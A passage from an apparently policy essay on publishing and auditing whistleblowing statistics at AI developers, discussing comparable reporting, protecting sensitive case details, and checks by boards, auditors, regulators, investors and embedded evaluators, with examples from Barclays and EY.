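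Figures can also mislead readers who lack the context. Birch could truthfully announce that it receives a typical number of reports and substantiates a typical share of them. If Alder published everything, it would have to admit that it had wrongly rejected a report and had not prevented two failures that staff foresaw. A journalist comparing the two announcements might well conclude that Alder had the problem. Explanatory notes would help, but solving this requires every developer to publish the same measures with the same definitions. Otherwise the companies that look hardest for their own mistakes will appear to make the most. No developer has much reason to go first, so common reporting probably requires an agreement between them or a law.

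The last objection is that concerns may contain secrets. AIWI replies that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets, which is true, but case files can. A report about a weak biological-weapons test, for example, might explain how to get around a model's refusals. This risk justifies withholding some details, but not the counts. A developer can publish how many concerns it received about dangerous capabilities, and how many led to further tests, without describing any of them. It can hold back a case summary until it has fixed the weakness.

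### Who could check the figures

Directors are the obvious people to start with, since they can demand any record the company has, but they usually see what executives prepare for them. PRI describes a 2016 case at the bank Barclays, in which board members received an anonymous letter about a recently hired senior employee. The chief executive, Jes Staley, considered the letter unfair and asked the bank's security department to find out who had written it. A New York regulator later imposed a $15 million fine. Any executive could be tempted to do the same, so whoever compiles the figures should be able to reach the board without going through the people the reports are about. Britain's financial regulator requires firms to make one director or manager responsible for the independence and effectiveness of their whistleblowing procedures, which at least gives staff and outsiders someone to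 hold to account.

An outside auditor can draw a random sample of closed cases, compare the published totals with the case system and contact people who reported. But the company pays the auditor, and auditors can mishandle warnings too. In 2016, the accounting firm EY received a report from one of its own employees about fraud at its client Wirecard, a payments company, and mishandled the investigation. Wirecard collapsed four years later. An auditor of an AI developer's channel would also need help from somebody who understands the tests. Otherwise, it could confirm that the company answered the engineer on time without noticing that the answer was wrong.

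Regulators can compel a company to hand over its records and can compare it with its competitors. After the Barclays affair, British regulators required the bank to report every year on how it handled whistleblowing. California's SB 53 puts no equivalent duty on AI developers, and the public summary it requires covers only reports that reach the Attorney General. Investors can only ask for information. In 2020, for example, Trillium Asset Management filed a shareholder proposal asking Alphabet, Google's parent company, to evaluate its whistleblower policies and practices.

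Evaluators who already work inside the companies, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, are better placed to judge technical concerns. They could send the test reports and rerun a sample of the tests that engineers had called too weak. If they were also allowed to read case files, people who raise concerns should be able to withhold their names from the evaluators. The companies can redact what these evaluators publish, so the agreement should bar companies from redacting the totals.
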